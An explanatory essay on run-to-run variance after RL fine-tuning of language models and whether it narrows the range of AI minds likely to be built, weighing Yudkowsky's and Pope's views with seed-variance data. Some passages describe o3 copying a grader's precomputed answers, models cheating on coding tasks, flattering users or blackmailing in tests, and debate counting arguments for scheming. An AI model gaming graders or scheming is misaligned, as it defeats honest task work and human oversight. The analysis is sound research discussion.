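# Does low run-to-run variance after reinforcement fine-tuning narrow the space of minds likely to be built?

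## What do "run-to-run variance" and "minds likely to be built" mean?

Run-to-run variance is how much trained AI models differ when developers repeat the same training procedure and change only its random elements. Machine-learning researchers usually measure it to check whether one method is really better than another. It also bears on a question about risk from advanced AI, which is what kinds of mind people are likely to build. "Mind" here loosely means any system, human or artificial, that reasons and acts towards goals, whether or not it is conscious. Far more kinds of mind are possible than anyone will ever build, and if repeated training produces nearly the same model each time, that may be evidence about which kinds to expect.

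### How reinforcement fine-tuning changes a model

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. This random picking is called sampling. The probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers called the model's parameters.

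Developers set a model's parameters in stages. In pretraining, they adjust the parameters so that the model assigns a higher probability to each token that comes next in an enormous body of text. Many developers then add supervised fine-tuning, which works the same way on a much smaller set of example answers. The base model is the result of these stages, before reinforcement learning (RL) starts.

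In *MLToolBench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put a model through both later stages to train it for machine-learning engineering, which includes inspecting datasets, editing code and running experiments. They had a stronger model attempt 80 training tasks 100 times each and filtered the resulting 8,000 records. They then trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an openly available model, to reproduce the actions in the remaining records, and used the result as their base model for RL.

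RL fine-tuning supplies no answers to imitate. The model attempts a task several times, and because sampling is random the attempts differ. A program, a person or another model scores each attempt. The training algorithm then changes the parameters so that the token choices in high-scoring attempts become more probable and those in low-scoring attempts less so. The changed model makes fresh attempts, and the cycle starts again; Yu and colleagues went round it 100 times. In the simplest version of their method an attempt scores 1 if it improves on a starting solution by a set margin and 0 if it does not, and the push that attempt *i* receives is its score minus the average for all *B* attempts at the same task:

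$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B} R_j$$

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25, so each success gets a push of +0.75 and each failure one of −0.25. If all eight fail, every push is zero and the model learns nothing from the task in that round. A clipping rule also removes any gain in the training objective from changing a token's probability by more than a set ratio in one update.

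The score only approximates what the developers want, so a model can earn a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. This is called reward hacking. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes an attempt in which OpenAI's model o3 had a 50-megabyte log to search, came across a file of the grader's precomputed answers, and copied them into its output.

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. Betley and colleagues discovered it by fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) also produced it through RL, using graders that rewarded incorrect answers (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). Its strength varies with the question, and Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found most of it on questions that the original model represents internally as similar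 to the training examples (*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*).

### What differs between two runs

A run is one complete execution of a training procedure and produces one model. The recipe is everything about the procedure that the developers fix in advance: the base model, the data, the rewards, and the algorithm and its settings. A random number generator makes the remaining choices. It starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence of choices.

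Yu and colleagues repeated their RL stage with the seeds 42, 1337 and 2026. Every run started from the same base model and used the same settings, with the same 80 tasks and 100 updates. The seed changed the order of the tasks and the outputs that the model sampled. These differences compound, because a lucky success early in one run shifts the parameters, which changes what the model tries next and so what there is to reward. One method in the study also kept a bank of solved examples that grew during training, and each run added only its own solutions to it.

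Numerical noise can make two runs differ even when they share a seed. Computers store numbers to a limited precision and round as they go, so the order of an addition can affect the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI developer Thinking Machines Lab, gives an extreme example in which (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. The order changes in practice because a server processes requests in batches whose size depends on how busy it is. The company sent a large Qwen model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with random sampling switched off so that the model always chose the most probable token. The 1,000 responses included 80 different versions, all identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 responses gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

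In RL the model's outputs are the training data, so a rounding error that changes one token can affect the parameters. Engineers can remove this noise, though this slows the runs somewhat. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that two RL runs of Qwen3-8B produced identical training curves once both the sampling and the arithmetic were fully repeatable. Run-to-run variance therefore disappears when the recipe and all the chance elements are fixed.

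Experiments are needed to show how much such small differences affect the final model. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites work by Summers and Dinneen in which changing a single bit of a network's starting parameters led to a vastly different final model. However, two models with quite different parameters can still behave alike. Because risk depends on behaviour, models must be compared by their measured traits.

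### Measuring the spread

Take some trait that a test can put a number on, such as the percentage of tasks a model solves or the percentage of conversations in which it lies. Train *n* models from one recipe with *n* different seeds, and write *x₁* to *xₙ* for their scores and *x̄* for the average. The usual measure of run-to-run variance is the sample standard deviation:

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2}$$

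Variance is strictly the square of *s*, but researchers mostly report *s* because it has the same units as the scores. *Signal and Noise* (2025) defines "seed noise" as *s*, calculated after averaging each run's scores over its last few saved versions to smooth out fluctuations at the end of training. It treats the effect of data order separately, whereas "seed" in this report includes data order.

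Yu and colleagues did three training runs in which they rewarded only final success. The resulting models succeeded in 48.0, 46.8 and 48.8 percent of attempts at 25 test tasks. The average is 47.9 percent and the standard deviation, *s*, is 1.0 percentage point.

A figure like this describes only one trait, and the same models can be similar on one trait and differ widely on another. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a model to reason in Greek, using supervised fine-tuning rather than RL, and ran the training three times, changing only the seed. Accuracy was 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 percent, and the share of answers that lacked the required final line was 10, 41 and 3 percent. Yet all three models reasoned in Greek practically all the time. They point out that this last result is a little less impressive than it looks, because a trait at its maximum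 has no room to vary upwards. Before trying a second seed, they had spent weeks interpreting differences between training datasets, all of which turned out to be smaller than the 7.7-point accuracy gap between their best and worst seeds. They compare repeating a run with a new seed to measuring one object twice to learn how precise the ruler is. Three runs give only a rough estimate of that precision, though. Their estimate of *s* was 4.4 points, with a 95 percent interval from 2.3 to 27.7.

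Some of the spread between runs may have nothing to do with training. A single finished model gets different scores on different days, because its answers to the test questions are themselves sampled. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports what happened when researchers tested nine fixed models 20 times each on mathematics problems, with no retraining in between. The standard deviations ranged from 5 to 15 percentage points. One of the tests had only 30 questions, so a single extra correct answer moved the score by more than 3 points. If test noise and training differences are independent of each other, their squares add:

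$$s^2_{\text{observed}} \approx \sigma^2_{\text{runs}} + \sigma^2_{\text{test}}$$

To measure how much training runs really differ, we have to estimate the test noise and subtract it. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports the variation from both retesting and retraining, for a method that trains a model on its own outputs. Retesting fixed models gave standard deviations of 0.2 to 1.2 points, and three independent training runs gave 0.3. On those tests, retraining the model changed its score about as much as retesting it did.

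The same may be true of the three runs by Yu and colleagues. Each score rests on 250 attempts. If every attempt were independent and had a 48 percent chance of success, chance alone would scatter the scores by about 3.2 points. The real test noise is smaller because the tasks were the same each time, and a model nearly always solves some of them and almost never solves others. But noise could still make up most of the measured 1.0-point spread, in which case the runs were even more alike on this trait than that figure suggests.

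### Possible minds and likely minds

Turning any such measurement into a judgement about risk requires a reference class, which is the set of cases used to estimate the odds for a new case. Suppose a commuter wants to know how likely tomorrow's 7:40 train is to be late, and 20 percent of all trains in the country run late, compared with 10 percent on this line and 2 percent of weekday 7:40s. All three figures can be correct, but the commuter would leave home at very different times depending on which one she used. The weekday 7:40s are the most similar to tomorrow's train, but there are fewer of them on record, and they no longer help predict delays if the operator changes the timetable.

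The widest reference class for future AI systems would be every mind that could exist. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, mapped this class in the 2008 essay *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*. All humans fit into a tiny dot on the map. Around the dot are minds smarter than ours that we would still recognise as people, then whatever those minds might grow into, and then everything else, including most possible AIs. Yudkowsky wrote that two AI designs might differ from each other more than a human differs from a petunia. Humans and petunias at least have a common ancestry, and their cells make energy with essentially the same molecular machine, while two artificial minds need not have any such connection.

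Yudkowsky was warning against sweeping statements. Any claim about all the minds that a trillion bits could specify has two to the trillionth power chances to be false, and any claim that at least one of them has some property has as many chances to be true. *Mind design space is wide*, a shorter statement of the idea on the reference site Arbital, adds that one may still think about the properties that most mind designs have.

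*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) makes a related point about goals. Its orthogonality thesis holds that how intelligent a system is places almost no limit, in principle, on what it ultimately wants. Intelligence here means roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. An extremely capable AI might, for example, care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. If the thesis is right, we can't assume that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also be wise enough to be kind.

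Both are claims about what is possible. Bostrom says in a footnote that the orthogonality thesis concerns logical possibility and does not imply that giving a superintelligent system some chosen goal would be easy in practice. He also thought one could predict a particular system's goals, for instance from its designers' intentions and competence. Elsewhere in the paper he says that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to create than one with human-like values. That claim does not follow from the thesis and needs its own evidence.

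Risk depends on what people actually build. If *T* is some dangerous disposition and *r* stands for a recipe that a developer might use, the chance that a newly built system has *T* is

$$P(T) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(T \mid r)$$

A mind counts as likely to be built if developers have a fair chance of using some recipe that has a fair chance of producing it. The sand-counter is possible, but it adds to the risk only to the extent that a real recipe might produce it. Run-to-run variance is the spread of outcomes when the recipe is fixed. The argument that the likely minds form a small cluster starts from that spread.

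## How does the argument from converging runs go?

The argument from RL runs is a narrow form of a more general argument about neural networks. In 2023 Yudkowsky said on a podcast that the space of minds was like a giant sphere with all humans in one tiny corner. Quintin Pope replied in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023) that this picture was badly misleading, because the minds people are likely to build fill very little of the sphere.

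### Pope's case for a small space of likely minds

Pope, an AI alignment researcher, begins with how data behave in high-dimensional spaces. A black-and-white photograph with a million pixels is a point in a million-dimensional space, with one dimension for the brightness of each pixel. Nearly every point in that space looks like static. The photographs people take lie on a manifold, which here means something like a thin, twisted sheet running through the space. The intrinsic dimension of a manifold is how many numbers it takes to specify a position on it. A thread coiled in a three-dimensional room has an intrinsic dimension of one, because the distance along the thread is enough to specify any point on it.

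Pope thinks the powerful minds that people could build in the near future also lie on a thin manifold, partly because few learning processes seem to produce such minds. Researchers have tried networks that edit their own parameters, designs found by simulated evolution, and networks that learn to train other networks. Most of these have worked less well than the standard approach, which is mostly learning to predict data, plus a relatively small amount of RL. Pope says the human brain learns in much the same way, although the AI researchers were mostly not trying to copy it. If evolution and engineering found the same solution separately, there may not be many others, although two searches are a small sample.

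The choice of training data is also limited. In 2023 the data was mostly human text, much of it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Pope argues that once the learning process and the data are fixed, few degrees of freedom remain in the resulting mind. Likely minds would then vary far less than possible minds and would resemble humans more than one might expect. Differences among likely minds would come more from their data than from their architecture or training algorithm.

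### The two studies behind it

To show that few degrees of freedom remain, Pope cites two experiments. In the first, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, joined parts of separately trained networks. One part, the encoder, turns an input into a vector, which is a list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow. The other part, the decoder, turns the vector into an output such as a label. If the same network is trained twice with different seeds, the two encoders give different vectors for the same input, so neither decoder can use the other run's encoder. But the angles between the vectors stay almost the same, as if someone had rotated the whole bundle of arrows. The researchers therefore chose a set of anchor examples, *a₁* to *aₖ*, and described each input *x* by the cosines of the angles between its vector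 *e* and the anchors' vectors:

$$r_x = \big(\cos(e_x, e_{a_1}),\ \ldots,\ \cos(e_x, e_{a_k})\big)$$

Rotating or rescaling all the vectors leaves this list unchanged. A decoder trained on such lists could then work with an encoder from another run without further training. Moschella and colleagues call this *zero-shot stitching*, and it also works between different architectures and datasets (*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, 2026). They also compared two well-known collections of English word vectors that other researchers had built from different text. The average cosine between a word's two vectors rose from 0.01 to 0.86 when they re-described both collections using 300 anchors.

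These results show that separately trained networks can learn much the same similarities between inputs. They don't show how a network uses that knowledge, and one network could use it to deceive people while another doesn't.

The other experiment restricts how a network's parameters can change during training. In *Low Dimensional Landscape Hypothesis is True*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2021) first trained image classifiers in the usual way, saving the parameters after each pass through the data. From these records they calculated the 40 directions that best captured the movement, each a fixed mixture of changes to all the parameters. They then reset the network to its starting point and retrained it, letting it move only along those directions. A network with 28.5 million parameters reached 70.2 percent accuracy this way on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, compared with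 68.9 percent after ordinary training. Pope describes this as a result about ImageNet, a larger and harder set of pictures, but in the 2021 version of the paper the network of that size was trained on CIFAR-100, and a smaller one needed 120 directions for ImageNet.

Pope infers that this technique would produce a manifold of possible "minds" with at most 40 dimensions. However, Li and colleagues got their directions from the first part of an ordinary run from the same starting point. They showed that the path of one run fits into a small subspace. A run that starts elsewhere may need a different subspace, so the result is weak evidence about how much separate runs differ. Pope grants that ordinary training is much less restrictive, but still expects the manifold it produces to have very few dimensions.

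*The training process of many deep networks explores the same low-dimensional manifold*, by Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, provides more direct support. It compared the predictions of networks with different architectures, sizes, training methods and starting parameters, and found that they all lay on one manifold with few effective dimensions. However, *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* found that the training error stopped falling when training was confined to the directions in which that error curves most sharply. Those are different directions from the 40 in the earlier study, so the two results are compatible, but training in a small set of directions evidently works only if they are the right ones.

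### Do human data make human-like minds?

Even if Pope is right about the manifold, Yudkowsky could still be right that humans occupy a small corner of mind space. A commenter on Pope's post imagined a mind space with 40 intrinsic dimensions, where all humans share the same position on 37 and vary on the other 3. If each dimension has ten distinguishable positions, humans would cover 1,000 of the 10⁴⁰ possible combinations. The commenter thought this was more or less what Yudkowsky had meant, since Yudkowsky had compared humans to cars of one make and model in different colours.

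Pope answered that the data do more than the architecture or the training algorithm to determine what kind of mind results. Training on human text could therefore bring a model very close to humans on the dimensions that matter for values and behaviour, without reproducing every quirk of the brain. Pope acknowledged huge gaps between what a language model learns from and what a brain learns from, and was surprised that models had come as close to humans as they had. If Pope is right, the number of dimensions matters less than which ones are determined by training on human text.

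Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, took a position between the two in November 2025. His essay *The space of minds* describes the space of intelligences as large, with all animals together occupying a point or small cloud in it. Evolution shaped animals to survive and reproduce. Training shapes a language model to imitate human text, then to collect rewards on set tasks, and commercial testing favours models that users like. Karpathy calls these models humanity's first contact with non-animal intelligence, but a muddled one, because they have absorbed so much that humans made. The essay also describes RL as a growing part of training. Pope's case assumed a relatively small amount of RL, so human text may shape newer models less than Pope expected in 2023.

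In a related dispute, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that current training methods would give a powerful AI preferences that are almost certain to conflict with ours. An online appendix lists behaviour they see as signs of alien drives, including models that cheated on coding tasks, flattered users or resorted to blackmail in tests. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that people do all these things, so the behaviour fits human drives better.

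Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that many different goals could make an AI act nice, and that most of these would lead to disaster if the AI pursued them hard. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. Nobody should suspect poison without specific evidence, they argue, even though one could say that most possible motives for sharing cookies are ungenerous. The comparison works because we know a lot about coworkers, but how much we know about AI systems is part of the dispute. One commenter on the essay also doubted that alienness matters much, since a superintelligent human with selfish preferences could be disastrous too.

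### Counting possible minds

Saying that mind space is broad, or that humans fill only a tiny part of it, requires a measure, a rule that assigns a size to any set of minds. We could count computer programs, in which case two programs with identical behaviour count twice, or we could count patterns of behaviour, in which case they count once. The same set of minds can be most of the space under one measure and almost none of it under the other. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who has often written with Pope, objected in online comments that people who call the space enormous have never justified their choice of measure. Her objection is fair, but it applies equally to Pope's claim that likely minds occupy a minuscule volume.

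Measures matter most when someone turns a count into a probability. The best-known example concerns deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training because doing so serves a different goal. Joe Carlsmith, who calls such a model a schemer, set out the counting argument in the 2023 report *Scheming AIs*. A model that is not scheming needs fairly specific goals to earn a high reward, whereas a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well in training helps with nearly all of them. More kinds of schemer than of non-schemer therefore earn a high reward, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith prefers to argue more loosely that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, and that the possibility deserves real weight unless we know why training would avoid it.

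Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parallel argument that has a false conclusion. In it, a network learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign a sum to every pair has about 430 million digits. The number of ways that get all 992 examples right also has about 430 million digits, and practically all of these give nonsense on the remaining pairs. By this argument, the network should memorise its examples and fail at everything else, but real networks learn to add. Networks that fail in this way do exist, and Tom Goldstein and colleagues made some by rewarding poor performance on examples outside the training set. In one of their comparisons, the bad networks did little better than chance on new examples, while an ordinary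 network that fitted the training data equally well scored 98.5 percent. The bad networks were often close to the good one in parameter space, but ordinary training did not find them.

Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, which gives every outcome the same probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. A falling die can turn to any angle, but it almost never comes to rest on a corner, so treating all angles as equally likely would give the wrong prediction. The principle also gives different answers depending on how the outcomes are divided. They conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

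In the discussion that followed, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger objected that they had counted the wrong things. He argued for counting the programs or parameter settings that produce each behaviour, because simple behaviours have more of them. For example, if every program is 100 bits long and must fit some points on a line, a program could use 20 bits to encode the rule for the line. The other 80 bits could then take any value without affecting the output, so 2⁸⁰ programs produce the line. If a list of the points takes 60 bits, at most 2⁴⁰ programs fit them by storing the list. This count correctly predicts that the learner will find the line. The addition example therefore does not discredit all counting, and Hubinger thinks a sound count can support concern about deceptive alignment. Critics answered that nobody had shown that more parameter settings produce schemers than honest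 models. Hubinger agreed that there was no airtight proof.

Carlsmith welcomed the essay but defended the looser argument with an example. Bob ate out in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about his tastes, we should think it quite likely that he chose a Chinese restaurant. Suppose we then learn that he went golfing last week, although the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. Counting venues would have misled us about golf, but it still seems reasonable for restaurants. Similarly, the fact that networks don't just memorise is little evidence about scheming unless memorisers and schemers share something that training avoids. It is hard to say what that would be, because a schemer pursues the same goal in training and afterwards. Carlsmith also said that good evidence about which models training favours would quickly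 outweigh any count, much as we would ignore the number of restaurants if we learned that Bob hated Chinese food.

### The argument from RL runs

Repeated training runs might supply evidence of that kind. The following reconstruction applies Pope's reasoning to RL fine-tuning:

1. When developers repeat RL fine-tuning with the same recipe and a new seed, the resulting models are much alike.
2. The powerful AI systems of the near future will come from RL fine-tuning runs.
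3. We should judge a new case by the known cases most similar to it, so the right reference class for those systems is the cluster of models that such runs produce.
4. Arguments that infer danger from the breadth of mind design space therefore lose most of their force.

Premise 1 is a matter of measurement, and its truth may depend on which traits one measures. Premise 2 is a forecast. It fits current practice, though a new training method could overturn it. The weak point is in step 3, which speaks of "the cluster". Premise 1 concerns runs that share a recipe, and future systems will come from many recipes, some of which nobody has tried yet. The reference class is therefore a mixture, with the same form as the earlier formula for a dangerous disposition:

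$$P(\text{mind}) = \sum_{r} P(r)\,P(\text{mind} \mid r)$$

Convergence across seeds means that the last factor, *P(mind | r)*, is narrow for the recipes people have tested. It is not evidence about *P(r)*, the chance that developers use a given recipe, and the narrow clusters that different recipes produce could still be far apart.

For a trait *x* that one can put a number on, the total variance splits into two parts:

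$$\operatorname{Var}(x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(x \mid r)\big]}_{\text{between seeds}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[x \mid r]\big)}_{\text{between recipes}}$$

A hypothetical developer is equally likely to use either of two training recipes. Models from one lie in 2 percent of conversations on average, models from the other lie in 30 percent, and the standard deviation between seeds is 1 percentage point for both. The variance between seeds is 1 and the variance between recipes is 14², or 196, so the overall standard deviation is √197, or about 14.04 points. If every seed of a recipe gave the same model, the overall standard deviation would still be 14 points. Agreement between seeds would therefore barely reduce uncertainty about how often the model will lie for someone who did not know which recipe the developer would use.

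The agreement is much more useful to someone who knows the recipe. If a developer has tested one model thoroughly and trains another in the same way, the first is a good guide to the second, at least on the traits that vary little. Low variance between seeds also makes it easier to study many recipes, because a single run of each shows roughly where its cluster lies.

The arguments from breadth lose more or less force depending on what they were meant to prove. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, so evidence about which minds are likely doesn't affect it. An argument that treats the next AI as a random draw from all possible minds does fail. That is the modest conclusion, and it barely depends on premise 1. Even if seeds made a large difference, developers would still draw from the outputs of their own recipes, and nobody has a recipe that samples evenly from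 every possible mind.

A much stronger conclusion is that we should expect a single, benign kind of mind. That would require different recipes to produce similar models, and those models to be safe. Pope's point about data is a reason to expect similarity, because developers who all train on human text may get similar models even if their methods differ. It also gives some hope of safety, to the extent that models pick up human values along with human language, though Pope still put the chance of doom at around 5 percent. Agreement between seeds cannot show that a recipe produces safe models, because a flaw in the rewards is part of the recipe and affects every run.

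## How alike are independent RL runs on one base model?

Deep RL agents trained from scratch, for example to play video games, often differed widely between random seeds. RL fine-tuning starts from a language model that already has many of the relevant skills, and repeated runs usually end with test scores within a point or two of each other. Fewer researchers have checked whether the runs also solve the same problems or change the same parameters, and the runs agree less on those measures.

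### Test scores

Because of RL's reputation for high variance, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, ran their recipe three times to learn how big a difference between two recipes had to be before it meant anything. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters (8B for short) on mathematics problems and tested it at intervals on 1,000 other problems, with 16 attempts at each. They then fitted a curve to each run, relating the success rate *R* to the amount of computing *C* spent so far:

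$$R = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here *R₀* is the success rate at the start, *A* is the ceiling that the curve approaches, *C*<sub>mid</sub> is the amount of compute needed for half of the total gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. The three ceilings agreed to within about 0.02. Some changes to the recipe moved the ceiling much more. In an early version, doing the arithmetic in the model's final layer at higher precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. But undoing one design choice at a time in the finished recipe left most of the ceilings roughly unchanged, so a change of recipe doesn't always matter more than a change of seed.

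The three 35B runs by Yu and colleagues succeeded in 47.9 percent of attempts on average, on test tasks built from the same templates as the training tasks. On ten tasks with new data sources or new things to predict, the same models scored 44, 42 and 43 percent, again with a standard deviation of 1.0 point. Yu and colleagues also did three runs that rewarded both final success and each action that became more probable when the model was shown summaries of correct solutions. Average success rose to 68.7 percent on the familiar tasks and 48.0 percent on the new ones, with standard deviations of 0.6 and 1.0 points. Changing the reward therefore moved the familiar-task score by 20.8 points, compared with about 1 point for changing the seed. If a developer were equally likely to use either reward, seeds would account for less than 1 percent of the total variance on the familiar tasks.

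Models can also get the same score while behaving differently. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained models to write programs for competition problems and varied the tests that a program had to pass to earn its reward. One recipe used only tests with small inputs, which a slow program can pass, and another used every test. They ran each recipe with three seeds on a 32B model and graded the resulting models on the full set of tests. The two recipes had indistinguishable success rates, 61.7 ± 0.5 percent after training on small-input tests and 61.6 ± 0.2 percent after training on all tests (± standard deviation between runs).

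The choice of tests changed how programs failed on hard problems, and it did so consistently across seeds. After training on small tests, 17.3 ± 1.3 percent of programs ran out of time or memory, compared with 8.7 ± 0.9 percent after training on all tests. Wrong answers and crashes together accounted for 37.5 ± 0.7 percent of programs after training on small tests and 49.0 ± 3.3 percent after training on all tests. The same pattern appeared at 7B, where success rates varied slightly more, with standard deviations of about 0.7 to 1.0 points.

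Few researchers use more than three seeds. In *SD-Search*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) used five for each of three ways to train a 3B model to answer questions using a search engine. Average accuracy over seven tests was 42.8 ± 0.8 and 40.4 ± 0.8 percent for the two RL methods, and 42.9 ± 0.7 percent for a method based on supervised fine-tuning. They say that supervised training generally varies less from seed to seed than RL. The difference between 0.7 and 0.8 hardly supports this, because a standard deviation estimated from five runs is uncertain by about a third. But the supervised method had the smallest or joint-smallest spread on each of the seven tests. The pattern can't hold everywhere, since Kirouane and Petrocheilos's supervised runs in Greek differed by up to 7.7 points.

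Many other measurements come from appendices in which researchers repeat a run to check that a new method's advantage is real. These include the appendices to *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026); *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), on mathematics; and *PRIOR* (2026), on questions about pictures and charts. The table lists their results for standard RL methods alongside the results above.

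| Study | Model size | Runs | Tests | Average score (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 35B | 3 | familiar engineering tasks | 47.9 | 1.0 |
| Yu and colleagues | 35B | 3 | new engineering tasks | 43.0 | 1.0 |
| Zheng and colleagues, all tests | 32B | 3 | programming problems | 61.6 | 0.2 |
| *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* | 9B | 3 | 14 visual benchmarks | 84.5 | 0.3 |
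| *The Illusion of Diversity* | 7B | 3 | six mathematics benchmarks | 58.9 | 0.4 |
| *The Illusion of Diversity* | 1.5B | 3 | six mathematics benchmarks | 48.4 | 0.5 |
| *PRIOR*, first base model | 7B | 3 | five visual benchmarks | 67.5 | 1.1 |
| *PRIOR*, second base model | 7B | 3 | five visual benchmarks | 69.6 | 0.2 |
| Ma and colleagues, their own method | 3B | 5 | seven question-answering benchmarks | 42.8 | 0.8 |

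*DAGent* (2026) adds three-seed results for 8B search agents, with standard deviations below 1.6 points on each of three benchmarks. A standard deviation estimated from three runs is very rough, but so many low estimates would be surprising if the true spread were usually large. The figures may somewhat understate that spread, because researchers tend to repeat recipes that already work. Khatri and colleagues, for instance, tested design changes in longer runs only if the changes had been stable in shorter ones.

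The two rows for *PRIOR* come from the same RL procedure applied to two base models, which differed in their supervised fine-tuning data. The spread in scores was nearly six times as large for runs from one base model as for runs from the other. If the true spreads were equal and the scores normally distributed, a ratio at least that large would occur in about 6 percent of such comparisons. This is therefore only weak evidence that some base models lead to more uniform runs than others.

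### Noise from small tests

A test with few questions can make trained models look less alike than they are. In the study by Ma and colleagues, the standard deviation between seeds was 0.6 to 1.5 points on the six tests with more than 2,400 questions each. On the smallest test, which had 125 questions, it was 2.2 to 2.8 points, or only about three questions.

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* found that scores varied most between repeated tests of the same model on two small mathematics benchmarks, AIME'24 (30 problems) and AMC'23 (40 problems). Running a model on different hardware could also change its AIME'24 score by up to 8 points. A researcher who trained two models with different seeds and tested each once could easily mistake this noise for an effect of the seed. The paper recommends averaging scores over at least ten test runs.

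The size of the noise is easy to bound. If a model with average success rate *p* makes *k* independent attempts at each of *n* problems, chance alone gives its score a standard deviation of at most

$$\sigma_{\text{test}} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{nk}}$$

*Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) reports three RL runs that scored 26.5, 24.2 and 24.6 percent on AIME'24, with 16 attempts at each problem. The standard deviation of the three scores is 1.2 points. Sampling noise alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 2.0 points for a model that succeeds a quarter of the time, so this test shows no sign that the models differ. Their averages over six tests were even closer, at 50.2, 50.2 and 49.5 percent.

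One way to remove the noise is to switch off random sampling during the test, so that a model gives the same answers every time. *WinDOM* (2026) did this with models that learn to find the spot on a computer screen that an instruction refers to, such as a button. Three RL runs started from the same base model, and the seed controlled the sampled outputs, the order of the training examples and which 8,000 examples the run used. The highest and lowest scores differed by 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 points on three tests. These differences came entirely from training, so they are some of the clearest evidence that runs of one recipe reach nearly equal scores.

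### Equal scores and different answers

Two models with the same score may still give different answers. Suppose each gets 80 out of 100 questions right. The number of questions that only one of them gets right can range from 0, if they fail on the same 20, to 40, if they have no failures in common. In general, if each model is right on a share *p* of the questions, where *p* is at least one half, the share that only one gets right can range from 0 to 2(1 − *p*). If their mistakes were independent, that share would be 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 32 percent in this example.

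Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, measured this kind of disagreement for supervised training. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older and much smaller language model, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks and compared every pair of seeds. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy averaged 85 percent with a standard deviation of 0.24 points, yet two runs typically gave different answers to 5 percent of the questions. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have differed on about 25 percent, so the runs mostly got the same questions wrong. Runs agreed less on WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Accuracy was 68 percent, and pairs differed on 21 percent of the items, about half of what independent mistakes would produce. On COPA, which asks for the likelier cause or effect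 of an event, pairs differed on 32 percent, but accuracy also varied widely by seed.

Comparisons of this kind are rarer for RL. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) grouped problems into difficulty levels by how often a trained model solved them, then checked whether models from different seeds put the same problems in the same group. It used the Jaccard index, the number of items two sets share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. With 32 attempts per problem, the index was 0.75 for models from different seeds and 0.80 for a single model assessed twice, so retesting one model reproduced about four fifths of the apparent disagreement between seeds. With 128 attempts, the figures rose to 0.83 and 0.88. The gap hardly shrank, which is consistent with a small but real difference between seeds, though the comparison with 128 attempts used just one pair of seeds.

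Runs may also differ in the range of problems they can solve. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) tested three RL runs on AIME problems. On average, the runs solved 8.4, 7.6 and 8.7 percent of problems in a single attempt, and they solved 43.3, 47.8 and 44.4 percent at least once in 256 attempts. The run with the lowest single-attempt rate solved the most problems in 256 attempts. The test was small, so this could be luck, but single-attempt averages would not show the difference whether or not it is real.

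Zheng and colleagues found a larger turnover in which problems were solved when they changed the recipe. They mixed the parameters of a model trained on small tests with those of one trained on all tests, in varying proportions, and also extrapolated beyond the two originals. The success rate on hard problems was nearly constant over a wide range of mixtures, but across the whole series, 47 percent of the problems were solved by some mixtures and not others. Some of this turnover must be noise, since each model had ten attempts per problem. But noise alone would not explain why neighbouring mixtures shared more than 80 percent of their solved problems while the most distant ones shared only about 55 percent.

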